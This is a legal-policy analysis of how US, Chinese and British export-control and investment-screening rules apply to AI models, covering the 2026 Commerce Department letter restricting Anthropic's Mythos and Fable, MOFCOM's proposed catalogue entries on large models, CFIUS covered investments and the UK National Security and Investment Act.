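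Commerce lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June it let organisations on an approved list and their foreign employees use Mythos without a licence, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The other requirements stayed in effect. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that on 30 June Lutnick announced that the controls in the 12 June letter "are withdrawn" and that neither Mythos nor Fable still needed a licence. Fable returned worldwide the next day, with a new filter that blocked the reported technique.

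Lutnick's announcement and Anthropic's account show that no part of the order survived, although the National Law Review reported in July that Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions. Anthropic had never released Mythos generally, and after 30 June it was still coordinating wider access with the government. That arrangement was no longer an export control, but a company that just had to shut down its best products may not feel free to ignore officials' wishes. According to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments, which included reporting security risks and working with the government on future releases.

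### The two legal grounds

One of the letter's two legal grounds was the power over emerging technologies in section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act. An export control expert cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said Commerce had never used that power before.

One objection is procedural. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2) before it treated the models as emerging technology. According to the National Law Review, nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, so the department seems to have omitted at least the public notice.

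It is also unclear whether a model is "technology" in the legal sense. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify any item whose development, production or use required Fable or Mythos. If the models were the controlled item, this was the first time Commerce had treated a whole model, and not just its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which covers diversion to foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for fearing this. To justify covering every country, the government could argue that someone in China can use an account opened in Canada, and that Anthropic had admitted it could not verify its users' identities. That is a reasonable argument for better identity checks, but a less convincing reason to treat every foreigner as a likely route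 to Chinese intelligence.

Even if both grounds were sound, they would only help Commerce decide which exports need a licence, but would not settle whether giving someone remote access to a model is an export.

### Does using a model export it?

The letter treated several quite different events alike:

| Event | Position under the EAR and BIS's opinions | Under the 12 June letter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sends a copy of the weights to a company in Dublin | Export | Licence needed |
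| A foreign employee in San Francisco inspects the weights | Probably a deemed export | Licence needed |
| A customer in Toronto asks the model a question | No export of software, though the answer might contain controlled technology | Licence needed |
| A foreign student in Boston asks the model a question | Probably no deemed export | Licence needed |

Exports and deemed exports do not always need a licence, so the letter changed the position even where the law clearly applied. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the most straightforward fit for export control. But he points out that a control on weights alone would apply to Anthropic's foreign researchers and not to ordinary users, and might bar some of the people needed to fix the jailbreak.

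*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, gives the fullest objection to treating users' access as an export. A deemed export requires a "release", and BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. Someone who sends Fable a question never sees its weights, architecture or source code, so it is hard to say what Anthropic has revealed.

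The government might answer that users can extract a model's abilities through "distillation", which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay replies with an analogy to object code, which the deemed export rule excludes even though engineers can reverse-engineer it. The analogy is strong for an ordinary customer but weaker for a laboratory that sends millions of questions to copy the model. The government could, however, act against that laboratory without cutting off everyone else.

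The government has a better argument if it focuses on the model's answers. Rozenshtein suggests that some outputs may themselves be "technology", because they contain information necessary to develop or use controlled items such as tools for cyberattacks. If a user in Minsk receives detailed, unpublished instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, that information has clearly crossed a border, and BIS's 2014 remark about technology left room for controlling it. Commerce could then argue that it had to block all foreign access as a precaution, because Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop such answers.

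That argument depends on the safeguards being inadequate, which was the point in dispute. It also doesn't match the letter, which covered the models and did not mention particular outputs or the controlled items they might help someone build. An answer the model has not yet written provides only potential access to technology. The outputs theory could support a requirement to block certain answers, but it gives much less support to requiring a Canadian to get a licence before using Fable to tidy a spreadsheet.

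Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official who worked on AI and chips, was more open to the government's position. He said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that it was unclear how the authorities fitted together to regulate API access, but that there were "probably ways you could do it". He had not yet seen the letter.

*Legion LegalTech v. United States* might have settled whether remote use is an export. Legion, an American legal-technology company that had built its platform on Fable, sued in Washington, DC, on 23 June. It asked the judge to vacate the order and indicated that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane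 (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The question therefore remains open, and BIS could try the same theory again.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had been working on this question for months before the letter. The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would add "remote access" to the events that Commerce can regulate, which already include exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It would cover a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would seem to cover the foreign student in Boston as well as the customer in Toronto, as long as the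 server is in a different place from the user.

The bill is awkward for the government because its supporters presented it as filling a gap in existing law. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that existing export controls "do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Mayer Brown infers that BIS would need new authority to do what it did to Anthropic.

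That inference is good but not conclusive, because only one chamber has passed the bill and legislators sometimes write a power into law just to remove doubt that it already exists. Another supporter, Gabe Amo, said more cautiously that the law does not "explicitly" cover remote access. BIS's conduct is stronger evidence for the inference. The bureau had urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

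BIS has since acted without the bill, at least for chips. WilmerHale considers the November 2026 control on data centres a significant exception to the 2009 opinion. However, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS maintains that since 2023 its rules had already barred the use of exported chips to supply computing power to Chinese companies.

The chip rule has a firmer basis than the Anthropic letter did, because BIS is restricting what a recipient does with chips that someone has exported or is about to export. A model running on a server in Virginia has not left the country. Even if a court upheld the chip rule, that would not mean Anthropic exports Fable when it answers a question from Toronto.

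The Remote Access Security Act looks unlikely to pass in this Congress. In early December congressional leaders agreed to add three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence package, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act was not one of them, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. If passed, it would give BIS much clearer authority over foreign use of closed models. It would give BIS no new authority over someone in Shanghai who downloads an open model and runs it on their own computer, because that person isn't using anything remotely.

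### Could a letter stop an open release?

BIS does not seem to have said whether it could use a letter to stop an American developer from publicly posting the weights of a model as capable as Mythos. No court has ruled on the question either, so the answer has to be inferred from the regulations.

The government would be in a stronger position than it was against Anthropic in one respect, because it would not have to argue that using a model is an export. Every foreign download sends the weights themselves abroad. Until Monday the weights are unpublished and therefore subject to the EAR. If BIS found the necessary risk of diversion, it could probably require a licence before the developer emailed the weights to a partner in Munich or showed them to a foreign employee.

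BIS's power to forbid the posting is less clear, because its guidance seems to exempt an upload that makes the material public. BIS could answer that it wrote that guidance with journal articles in mind. The developer probably has the better argument, since BIS has read the exclusion as the developer does for many years. But the developer would risk criminal penalties if that reading proved wrong, and most companies would wait.

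BIS would have a stronger legal case if it amended section 734.7 to keep such weights controlled even after publication, as it did for gun files. The developer would then probably have to rely on the First Amendment.

By Monday evening, once the weights are public, the exclusion applies and BIS can no longer use section 744.22(b). Even if it could, a letter would achieve little. Anthropic switched Fable off within hours, but a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. A letter could therefore work against an open release only if officials learned what the model could do and acted before the upload, and only if the developer was within their jurisdiction. BIS has repealed its special rule for weights trained abroad on American chips, so it usually could not restrict a Chinese company's release.

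The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that the publication exclusion might also have protected Fable, because the exclusion covers widely disseminated software. This seems wrong, at least for the model itself. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, but the public could not obtain or redistribute a copy.

### The executive order and voluntary testing

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, an executive order created a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release and disclaimed any mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. McGuire argued that the letter showed the scheme was mandatory in practice. OpenAI's behaviour gives that view some support. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

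Officials finished the testing framework in August but did not plan to publish it, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Under the framework, the government evaluates models' cyber capabilities before public release. People familiar with it said it covers only closed, "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk. What counts as state of the art is unclear.

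The White House has not explained why it left out open-weight models, but Tech Brew suggests two likely reasons. One is that anybody who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards, so reviewing them would achieve little. The other is that the administration wants American companies to release more open models to compete with Chinese ones. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said the administration is "extremely interested" in building American open source.

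The industrial reason is the more convincing of the two. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, which is a reason to test its underlying abilities more carefully before release, not to skip the test. Anthropic could add a filter to Fable after Amazon found the jailbreak, but the developer of an open model could not add one to copies people had already downloaded.

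## Does China treat an open release as an export?

China will treat the first public release of the most advanced models' weights as a technology export if MOFCOM adopts the rules it proposed in October 2026. The release would need a licence, which MOFCOM would grant automatically, and MOFCOM's controls would no longer apply to the weights once they were public. In the United States, by contrast, the EAR do not cover a public release of model weights.

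### The catalogue and the TikTok listing

China's catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted dates from 2001. The government revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and July 2025, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*. The 2025 revision added a method of making battery cathodes and removed a ban on exporting a traditional Chinese building technique.

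The restricted class is much longer than the prohibited class, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University. Other regulations set out how officials review applications. An exporter of restricted technology needs a letter of intent before it begins substantive negotiations or signs a contract, and then needs an export licence, according to the National Law Review (2026). This procedure suits a sale to a known customer but is hard to apply to an open release, because the developer negotiates with nobody and doesn't know who will download the file.

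MOFCOM said in its 2025 notice that technology with both civilian and military uses belongs under China's separate dual-use rules, which also cover some software. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported that on 30 November 2026 MOFCOM used these rules to control certain legged robots and related software, including systems that collect data and train models. A Chinese software company may therefore have to check both lists.

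The catalogue's best-known software entry dates from August 2020, when MOFCOM restricted exports of technology that analyses data to make personalised recommendations. The first Trump administration had threatened to ban the video app TikTok unless it sold its American assets to an American company, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, uses such technology to choose which videos each person sees. The entry did not name TikTok, but it meant that ByteDance would need a Chinese licence to transfer its recommendation algorithm to an American buyer.

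### Which models would the new entries cover?

MOFCOM and the science ministry issued Announcement 48 on 16 October 2026. It proposes 40 additions to the catalogue, 23 of them on AI. Jincheng Tongda & Neal count six prohibited AI entries and 17 restricted ones. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists AI agents, chip design, tools for finding software vulnerabilities and the technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips into one cluster among these entries.

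The entry that matters most for open releases would restrict the "core technology" of large models. This includes the weights, key checkpoints (copies that developers save during training), source code, architecture, and techniques for training the model or running it faster. A model falls under the entry if it meets any one of three tests:

1. its developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations to train it;
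2. it has at least two trillion parameters, which are roughly the same thing as weights;
3. its capabilities are world-leading, which means a place in the global top ten at the time of export.

The first figure, which BIS used in its now-repealed control on model weights, would cover no Chinese model that was public in October. ChinaTalk, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, put the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models had already passed two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0.

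Many Chinese developers use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the network works on each token, so a very large model can need only modest computation. One of the four, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters but, going by its name, uses only 95 billion at a time. At the usual six operations per active parameter per token, it would take about 175 trillion tokens of training to reach 10^26 operations, compared with about 7 trillion for a model of the same size that used every parameter for every token. Because China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, regulators have a better chance of catching its leading models by counting parameters than by measuring computation.

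However, a developer could avoid the rule by limiting its model to 1.9 trillion parameters. That may become a disadvantage as competitors build larger models. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models of five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

The ranking test is much vaguer. The draft refers to public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China or abroad, without naming any. A model might qualify on overall performance, safety, training efficiency or how often people use it. ChinaTalk notes that rankings frequently disagree, and that the test could cover a fairly weak model with one narrow strength. Although a developer can count parameters before training starts, it can't know whether its model will be in a top ten on the day of release.

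### The separate tests for training data

Two more entries depend on a model's training data. MOFCOM proposes to restrict exports of large models that provide services after training on "important data", and to prohibit exports of those trained on "core data", a more sensitive category in Chinese data law. The cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

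Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal both list these data tests separately from the size tests, as does an Associated Press report, KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). A three-trillion-parameter model trained only on public web pages would therefore need a licence because of its size, and a much smaller model could need one because of its data. Some press accounts combined the tests. The Straits Times described a restriction on models that are trained on important data *and* either contain at least two trillion parameters or rank in the top ten. On that account, a developer could freely export the three-trillion-parameter model.

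The important-data entry has two exclusions. The first applies if the important data can lawfully be obtained from public sources. The second applies if important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the data the developer used and three other conditions are met: the important data did not materially improve the model's ability to do core research in the field concerned, the developer took the necessary security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that these exclusions do not exempt a model that meets one of the size tests.

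### What is already in force?

The bans and licence requirements are still proposals. The consultation closed on 15 November, and China seems not to have published a final catalogue by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, still describes the additions as proposed.

Registration, by contrast, has been compulsory since 16 October. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies must first register with MOFCOM in any of these cases:

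1. they transfer ownership of the technology to someone abroad;
2. they authorise the use abroad of technology held in China, for example by licensing a patent or a model's weights;
3. the technology's owner or actual controller becomes a foreign person or company;
4. MOFCOM expressly requires registration in some other situation.

The duty also covers exports begun but not completed by 16 October. Exporters have to decide for themselves whether their technology is on the draft list. Registration is a filing, not an approval, according to the National Law Review, and it doesn't replace any licence that existing law requires. Announcement 48 does not yet forbid the export of technology in the proposed prohibited class, though the current catalogue or China's data laws might.

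The change-of-control trigger applies to company deals, and ChinaTalk connects it with Meta's purchase of the AI start-up Manus, which the Chinese authorities reversed. A minority investment that changes neither the owner nor the actual controller would not by itself require registration. But MOFCOM has not defined "actual controller" for this purpose, so it is harder to tell whether a small stake with unusual powers requires registration.

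None of the triggers mentions open releases. The second fits best, since an open licence authorises people in any country to use the model. The registration form also asks about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. But the form also asks for the recipient, the destination and the estimated value, according to Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026). A developer posting free weights on a public website has no single answer to any of these questions.

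ChinaTalk found no precedent for interim registration in earlier revisions of the catalogue. It suggests that officials want better information before they decide what to license. The delay also gives developers a reason to release models sooner, because a model that is already public when the catalogue changes will fall outside it.

### Which routes abroad count as exports?

MOFCOM explained its approach in questions and answers published with the announcement. What matters is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it. For a large model in the restricted class, the proposed results are as follows:

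| How the model reaches people abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Someone sends weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| The developer posts new weights for anyone to download | Export, with an automatic licence |
| The developer gives unpublished weights to a foreign customer to run | Export, with an ordinary licence |
| The developer runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Export, possibly with an automatic licence |
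| Foreign users reach the model through an API, app or website | Not an export of the model |
| A lightweight version runs on users' own devices | Not an export of the model |

The first two rows differ in whether the technology is already public. MOFCOM would exclude AI technology that has already entered the public domain, for instance through an open-source release or an academic paper. According to the National Law Review, a first release does not count as already public, so the developer would have to use the automatic licence. MOFCOM's wording supports this reading because it lists open-sourcing among the technology exports that would qualify for easier treatment. The list also includes Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards.

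MOFCOM expects that companies using this route could generally export as soon as they file. It has not yet published the procedure or eligibility conditions. It is also unclear whether "open-sourcing" covers releasing weights under a licence that limits commercial use, which many people would call open-weight but not open-source.

The exclusion for public technology would not cover the parts of a model that its developer keeps private. Most Chinese developers who publish weights keep their training code private. If one of them emailed that code to a partner in Singapore, and the model met one of the size tests, the developer would be exporting restricted technology even though anyone could download the finished model. The developer would need an ordinary licence unless the work counted as joint research or qualified for another easier route.

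MOFCOM would require a licence for publishing a model's weights but not for ordinary use through an API. The US position is nearly the opposite. In its June letter to Anthropic, the US Commerce Department treated a foreigner's use of a closed model as an export, while American law exempts published weights. MOFCOM's position on APIs is easier to defend, because the customer gets answers while the weights stay on the developer's server.

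The server's location still matters. If a Beijing company copies unpublished weights to a data centre in Frankfurt, that copy is an export even if its European customers only use an API. MOFCOM would allow automatic licences for a developer's own cloud abroad and for other cases where the risk is "relatively controllable". It is unclear whether rented servers would qualify, which matters commercially because companies such as Z.ai offer their models through Amazon's cloud service. The question does not arise for weights that are already public.

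"Lightweight" is also undefined. A compressed model built into a phone would probably qualify. Jincheng Tongda & Neal caution that calling a model on-device won't be enough, and that a company should look at what it hands over.

### What happens to prohibited technology?

Automatic licences would be available only for restricted technology. A developer that had trained a model on core data and used the model to provide services could not lawfully publish the weights, and could not get a licence to do so. The prohibited class would also include certain AI tools that write malicious code and change it to avoid detection, if they could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

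An agent's class can depend on its purpose. Agents that reach set performance levels would be restricted, but those made specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work would be prohibited. A developer could therefore get an automatic licence to publish a powerful general-purpose agent, but could not publish a version designed to run a power grid.

According to Akin, the public-domain exclusion applies to every AI entry, including the prohibited ones. Read literally, the exclusion would remove a prohibited model from the controls once someone had published it, even unlawfully. It might then protect people who passed on copies, but it seems very unlikely to excuse the developer who first published the model, because the weights were not public when that export took place.

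MOFCOM's answer about APIs also mentions only restricted models. Its reasoning, that an API customer abroad receives no model technology, would apply to any class of model. But MOFCOM has not expressly confirmed this for models trained on core data, and the entry itself refers to models that provide services. A company would be sensible to ask MOFCOM before offering foreigners access to such a model.

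### The first registrations

A week after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered under the new system without difficulty (*中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, 2026). According to the account, the two leading developers then completed open releases and licensing for use overseas, but it did not name the models or the destinations.

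MiniMax confirmed that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some recent and upcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*, which cites Reuters. This is good evidence that at least one developer treats an open release as something it must register, although none of the listed triggers mentions one. It also shows that a company can register a model before releasing it.

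DeepSeek's registration is more puzzling, because ChinaTalk found that none of the company's models had passed two trillion parameters. DeepSeek may have registered because of the ranking test, or because it had a larger model ready. It may also have been cautious, since registering takes little effort and failing to register when required could be awkward.

Registration does not involve a decision to approve or refuse, so The Business Times overstated what happened when it reported that the two companies had won "approval". The speed of the process shows that officials did not use registration to hold up these releases. It is weaker evidence of how they will handle licences, the first stage at which they will be able to formally refuse.

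### A routine filing or a lever?

MOFCOM describes the revision as regular administrative work not aimed at any country, and says most AI technology will remain free to export. Yuyuan Tantian adds that officials began consulting companies in the first half of the year and adjusted the AI entries as the industry developed. It also points out that MOFCOM's answers give more detail about what is not controlled than about what is.

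The state newspaper Global Times offers a different motive in *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*. It complains that some American funds, responding to US limits on investment in China, have required Chinese companies to leave the country. It cites an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen business and moved its team and technology to the United States. If that was the main worry, the ownership and control triggers are the important part of the announcement, and open releases are a side issue that MOFCOM has tried not to affect.

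Others see a warning. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can stop the flow of open models, though it is not doing so now. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors, quoted in a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, called the proposal "more than routine maintenance" and noted that it targets industries in which China has a growing lead.

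Thorbecke's reading fits the legal design better, even if officials have no current plans to block releases, because automatic treatment still involves a licence. To stop a release, MOFCOM could narrow the conditions for automatic treatment or move a type of model into the prohibited class. BIS would probably have to amend its definition of "published" to do the same. The TikTok listing shows that Chinese officials are willing to revise the catalogue during a dispute.

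Chinese authorities would have a strong reason to hesitate before refusing a release, because open weights have helped Chinese developers win users and trust abroad. ChinaTalk credits openness with much of the developers' success. Foreign companies that feared a sudden cut-off might build on other models instead. A refusal would also affect only the next release, since people abroad would keep the copies they had already downloaded.

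## Does foreign investment screening reach software companies and open-source projects?

Investment screening applies to software companies whether they sell their products or give them away, but it usually does not apply to the software itself. In the United States and the EU, officials can intervene only when somebody invests in a business. Under British law, they can sometimes also intervene when somebody gains a right to use source code.

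### Which deals can CFIUS review?

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of a US business in any industry, including a company that makes a free photo editor. Control means the power to decide important matters, such as selling the company's main assets or choosing its senior managers. The regulations set no minimum ownership percentage, so a minority investor with strong veto rights can have control.

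CFIUS can also review some smaller stakes, known as "covered investments". These arise only in a "TID US business" (the letters stand for technology, infrastructure and data). Such a business makes or develops critical technologies, performs certain functions for critical infrastructure, or holds sensitive personal data about Americans. The investor must also gain at least one of these rights:

1. access to important technical information that is not public;
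2. a seat on the board, a place there as an observer, or the right to nominate someone;
3. a say in certain decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, beyond voting its shares.

Even a small stake can be a covered investment. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Mandatory declarations*, a foreign company buys 4 per cent of a manufacturer of critical technology, with the right to send an observer to board meetings.

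A software company is most likely to qualify through its technology or its data. The data test covers identifiable records such as health, financial and location data, generally once a company holds them for more than a million people. A company that publishes all its code could therefore still qualify through the data it holds if it also runs a hosted version for hospitals.

### How does "critical technology" depend on the export lists?

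The Treasury Department defines critical technologies using other agencies' controls rather than a list of its own. The definition covers the State Department's munitions list and many entries on the Commerce Department's control list, including those that implement Wassenaar and similar agreements. It also covers certain nuclear and biological items, and emerging technologies that Commerce controls under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. § 4817). Software classified as EAR99 is not a critical technology.

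Published software doesn't count as a critical technology either, because it is outside the EAR and so cannot be on Commerce's list. Publishing an advanced encryption program does not make a company a TID business, even if the program would be useful to a foreign army. But if the company has also written an encryption module that falls under ECCN 5D002 and keeps it on a private server, it is developing a critical technology.

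Now that BIS has repealed ECCN 4E091, the weights of closed AI models are EAR99 unless another entry covers them. A company could therefore own one of the world's best models without that making it a TID business, though its customer data or other technology might. A foreign takeover would still be open to review, because the control test does not depend on technology.

BIS can change what counts as a critical technology without the Treasury amending its rules. Its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, sent before the repeal, relied partly on section 1758. If the models were validly controlled under that section, they were arguably critical technologies until Commerce withdrew the letter. A foreign investor who took a small stake and a board seat in Anthropic during that period might therefore have made a covered investment.

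### When do the parties have to file?

Most filings are voluntary, although CFIUS can open a review of a deal that nobody reported. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* describes two forms of filing, a short declaration that leads to a 30-day assessment and a full notice that leads to a 45-day review. When filing is mandatory, the parties must file at least 30 days before they complete the deal.

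Filing is mandatory in two situations. One is when a foreign government has a substantial interest (at least 49 per cent) in an investor that is acquiring a substantial interest (at least 25 per cent) in a TID business.

The other depends on whether the company would need US authorisation to export its critical technology to the investor. The parties treat the investor as the end user and its principal place of business, or nationality if the investor is an individual, as the destination. They may have to do the same for the investor's large shareholders. In one of the regulation's examples, a company from Country F buys an American manufacturer whose technology needs a licence for Country G but not for Country F. The parties must file because a citizen of Country G owns 25 per cent of the buyer.

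Most licence exceptions don't affect this test, but License Exception ENC, which covers encryption, does. The parties don't have to file on this ground if all of the company's critical technologies are eligible for export to the investor under ENC. Encryption is probably the most common listed technology in ordinary software, so the exception removes this filing requirement for many software companies.

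According to a note in the Code of Federal Regulations, an item counts as "eligible" only if the company has met any requirement that would come before a real export, even if it doesn't plan to export anything. BIS explains that some encryption items become eligible for ENC only after the company submits a classification request. A company that has sold only to American customers may never have submitted one, and an investor's lawyers may discover the omission shortly before closing.

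The exception removes only the duty to file, and CFIUS can still review the deal. In its February 2026 *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program*, the US Treasury asked for comments on a faster process for trusted foreign investors. This process would not change which deals CFIUS can review, and Dechert cautions against describing it as a change in the committee's jurisdiction.

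### Eight per cent and a board seat

Suppose a fund in Seoul buys 8 per cent of a company in Denver, along with one of its seven board seats. The company's only product is an open-source database, and it earns its money from support contracts. The fund has no vetoes, so it probably does not control the company. But a board seat is one of the three rights that can make a purchase a covered investment, so this one could be covered if the Denver company is a TID business.

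CFIUS probably has no jurisdiction over a foreign fund's noncontrolling investment in a software company if all the company's code is public and it holds no sensitive data. The fund's director may hear about unreleased features and help choose the next chief executive, but that matters only if the company has critical technology, a critical infrastructure role or sensitive data.

The deal becomes a covered investment if the company keeps an unreleased encryption module that falls under 5D002. Exporting the module to South Korea would require authorisation, so the parties must file unless the module and the fund are eligible for ENC. If the company instead runs a hosted service that stores medical records for two million Americans, CFIUS can review the deal because of the data. The parties would have to file only if a foreign government had the necessary interest in the fund and the fund was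 buying at least 25 per cent.

If a company develops in private and publishes every few months, its filing duty can depend on its release schedule, because the screening rules borrow the export definitions. For mandatory filings, the parties generally assess the company's critical technology as of the date they sign a binding agreement. A module published the week before that date is outside the EAR if it meets the conditions for public encryption code, but one due for release the week after is still unpublished.

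### Forking, hiring and licensing

The fund might get more of what it wants without buying shares. It could "fork" the database, copying the public code and developing it separately. It could also hire the maintainers, who decide which changes go into the official version, or license the company's private testing tools.

| What the fund does | Position under CFIUS's rules | Position under US export law |
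|---|---|---|
| Forks the public code | No investment to review | Outside the EAR, if any encryption code meets the conditions |
| Hires three maintainers | Normally no acquisition of a business | A licence may be necessary if they share unpublished, controlled technology |
| Takes a non-exclusive licence to private tools | Normally no acquisition of a business | Sending the tools to Seoul is an export |
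| Buys the tools with the staff, contracts and customers behind them | Possibly control of a US business | Each transfer of unpublished software or technology needs checking |
| Buys 8 per cent and a board seat | Covered investment if the company is a TID business | No export unless someone transfers software or technology |

Hiring the maintainers could give the fund far more influence over the database than having one of seven directors would. CFIUS normally can't review such hiring because a group of employees is not a business, but it might be able to if the fund also took over the assets they worked with. Its rules also cover arrangements designed to evade review, so splitting an acquisition into hires and a licence would not reliably avoid review.

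Export law fills part of this gap, but only for unpublished material. The maintainers can still take their general skill and knowledge of the public code to Seoul.

### Control of code in Britain

Britain's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* covers assets as well as companies, and gives source code, algorithms, databases, software and trade secrets as examples. It does not list model weights, but they almost certainly qualify because information with economic value counts as an asset.

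A review requires a "trigger event", which for an asset happens when someone gains control of it. "Control" has an unusually broad meaning here. A person gains it by acquiring a right or interest in the asset, or in relation to it, that lets them do either of the following:

1. use the asset, or use it to a greater extent than before;
2. direct or control how others use it, or do so to a greater extent than before.

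Use includes altering, exploiting and destroying the asset. The person doesn't have to own it or keep others from using it. Code written abroad can also qualify if someone uses it in connection with activities in the United Kingdom or with supplying goods or services to people there.

The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act* guidance for universities confirms that both exclusive and non-exclusive licences can be acquisitions of control. In one example, a company joins a university research project and later takes up an option for a non-exclusive licence to the results. The government may review the licence if it reasonably suspects a risk to national security. In another example, a research centre gains use of a partner's software and laboratory equipment.

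Nobody has to notify the government before acquiring an asset, even in the 17 sensitive sectors where company acquisitions may need approval. Officials can still "call in" a deal for review if they learn about it another way. According to *Call-in for national security*, the Act's explanatory notes, they can generally do so up to five years after the acquisition, but no later than six months after the minister becomes aware of it. Parties who want certainty can notify voluntarily.

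The University of Manchester agreed to license its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision-sensing technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, which planned to develop, make and sell products with it. Notification wasn't mandatory because the licence concerned an asset, but the government received a voluntary notice, according to Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022). On 20 July 2022 the business secretary blocked the licence, the first deal the government had stopped under the Act.

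The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) states briefly that the technology had dual-use applications, that it could be used to build defence or technological capabilities, and that the risk would arise when the intellectual property reached the Chinese company. This is very close to the reasoning behind an export control. The order did not allege that the company would gain any influence over the university.

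In January 2023 the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy eased the order slightly. Its *Publication of notice of final order variation* (2023) let the university share the technology in certain circumstances if the minister agreed, and clarified the university's obligations regarding its employees, but kept the block on the licence. If an American university had granted the same licence, CFIUS would normally have had no business acquisition to review, and export law would have been the main obstacle. British exporters may have to deal with both investment screening and export controls, because clearance under one does not count as permission under the other.

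### Does an open licence give someone control?

Read literally, the British Act might cover ordinary use of open-source software. An open licence gives each user a legal right to run, copy and change the code. That right counts even though it is free and everyone else has it too, and the Act has no general exclusion for published material. A company that starts using a British open-source library could therefore have gained control of a qualifying asset, whether the company is in Shanghai or Leeds, because the Act applies to buyers of every nationality.

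Hobbyists are mostly exempt because, under section 11, an individual does not gain control of an asset by acquiring it for purposes wholly or mainly outside their trade, business or craft. This exception does not apply to assets on certain export control lists, but public-domain software is usually not on those lists.

The literal reading has some support in the Russell Group's *Note on complying with the National Security and Investment (NSI) Act* (2022), which records discussions between research universities and the business ministry. The note treats even a non-exclusive licence as a trigger event, simply because it gives a right to use the asset. But the universities were thinking of particular research partners, and the note is not official guidance.

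There are better arguments against applying the Act to an open licence. The minister must suspect that a particular acquisition creates a risk and must give the acquirer a copy of the call-in notice, but a public release may have thousands of acquirers whom nobody can name. Stopping one of them would achieve nothing while the rest kept their copies. The Russell Group also quotes a ministerial statement that the Act covers assets mainly so that officials can act when someone buys an asset instead of the company that owns it, and a business that downloads a public software library is not avoiding a takeover review in this way.

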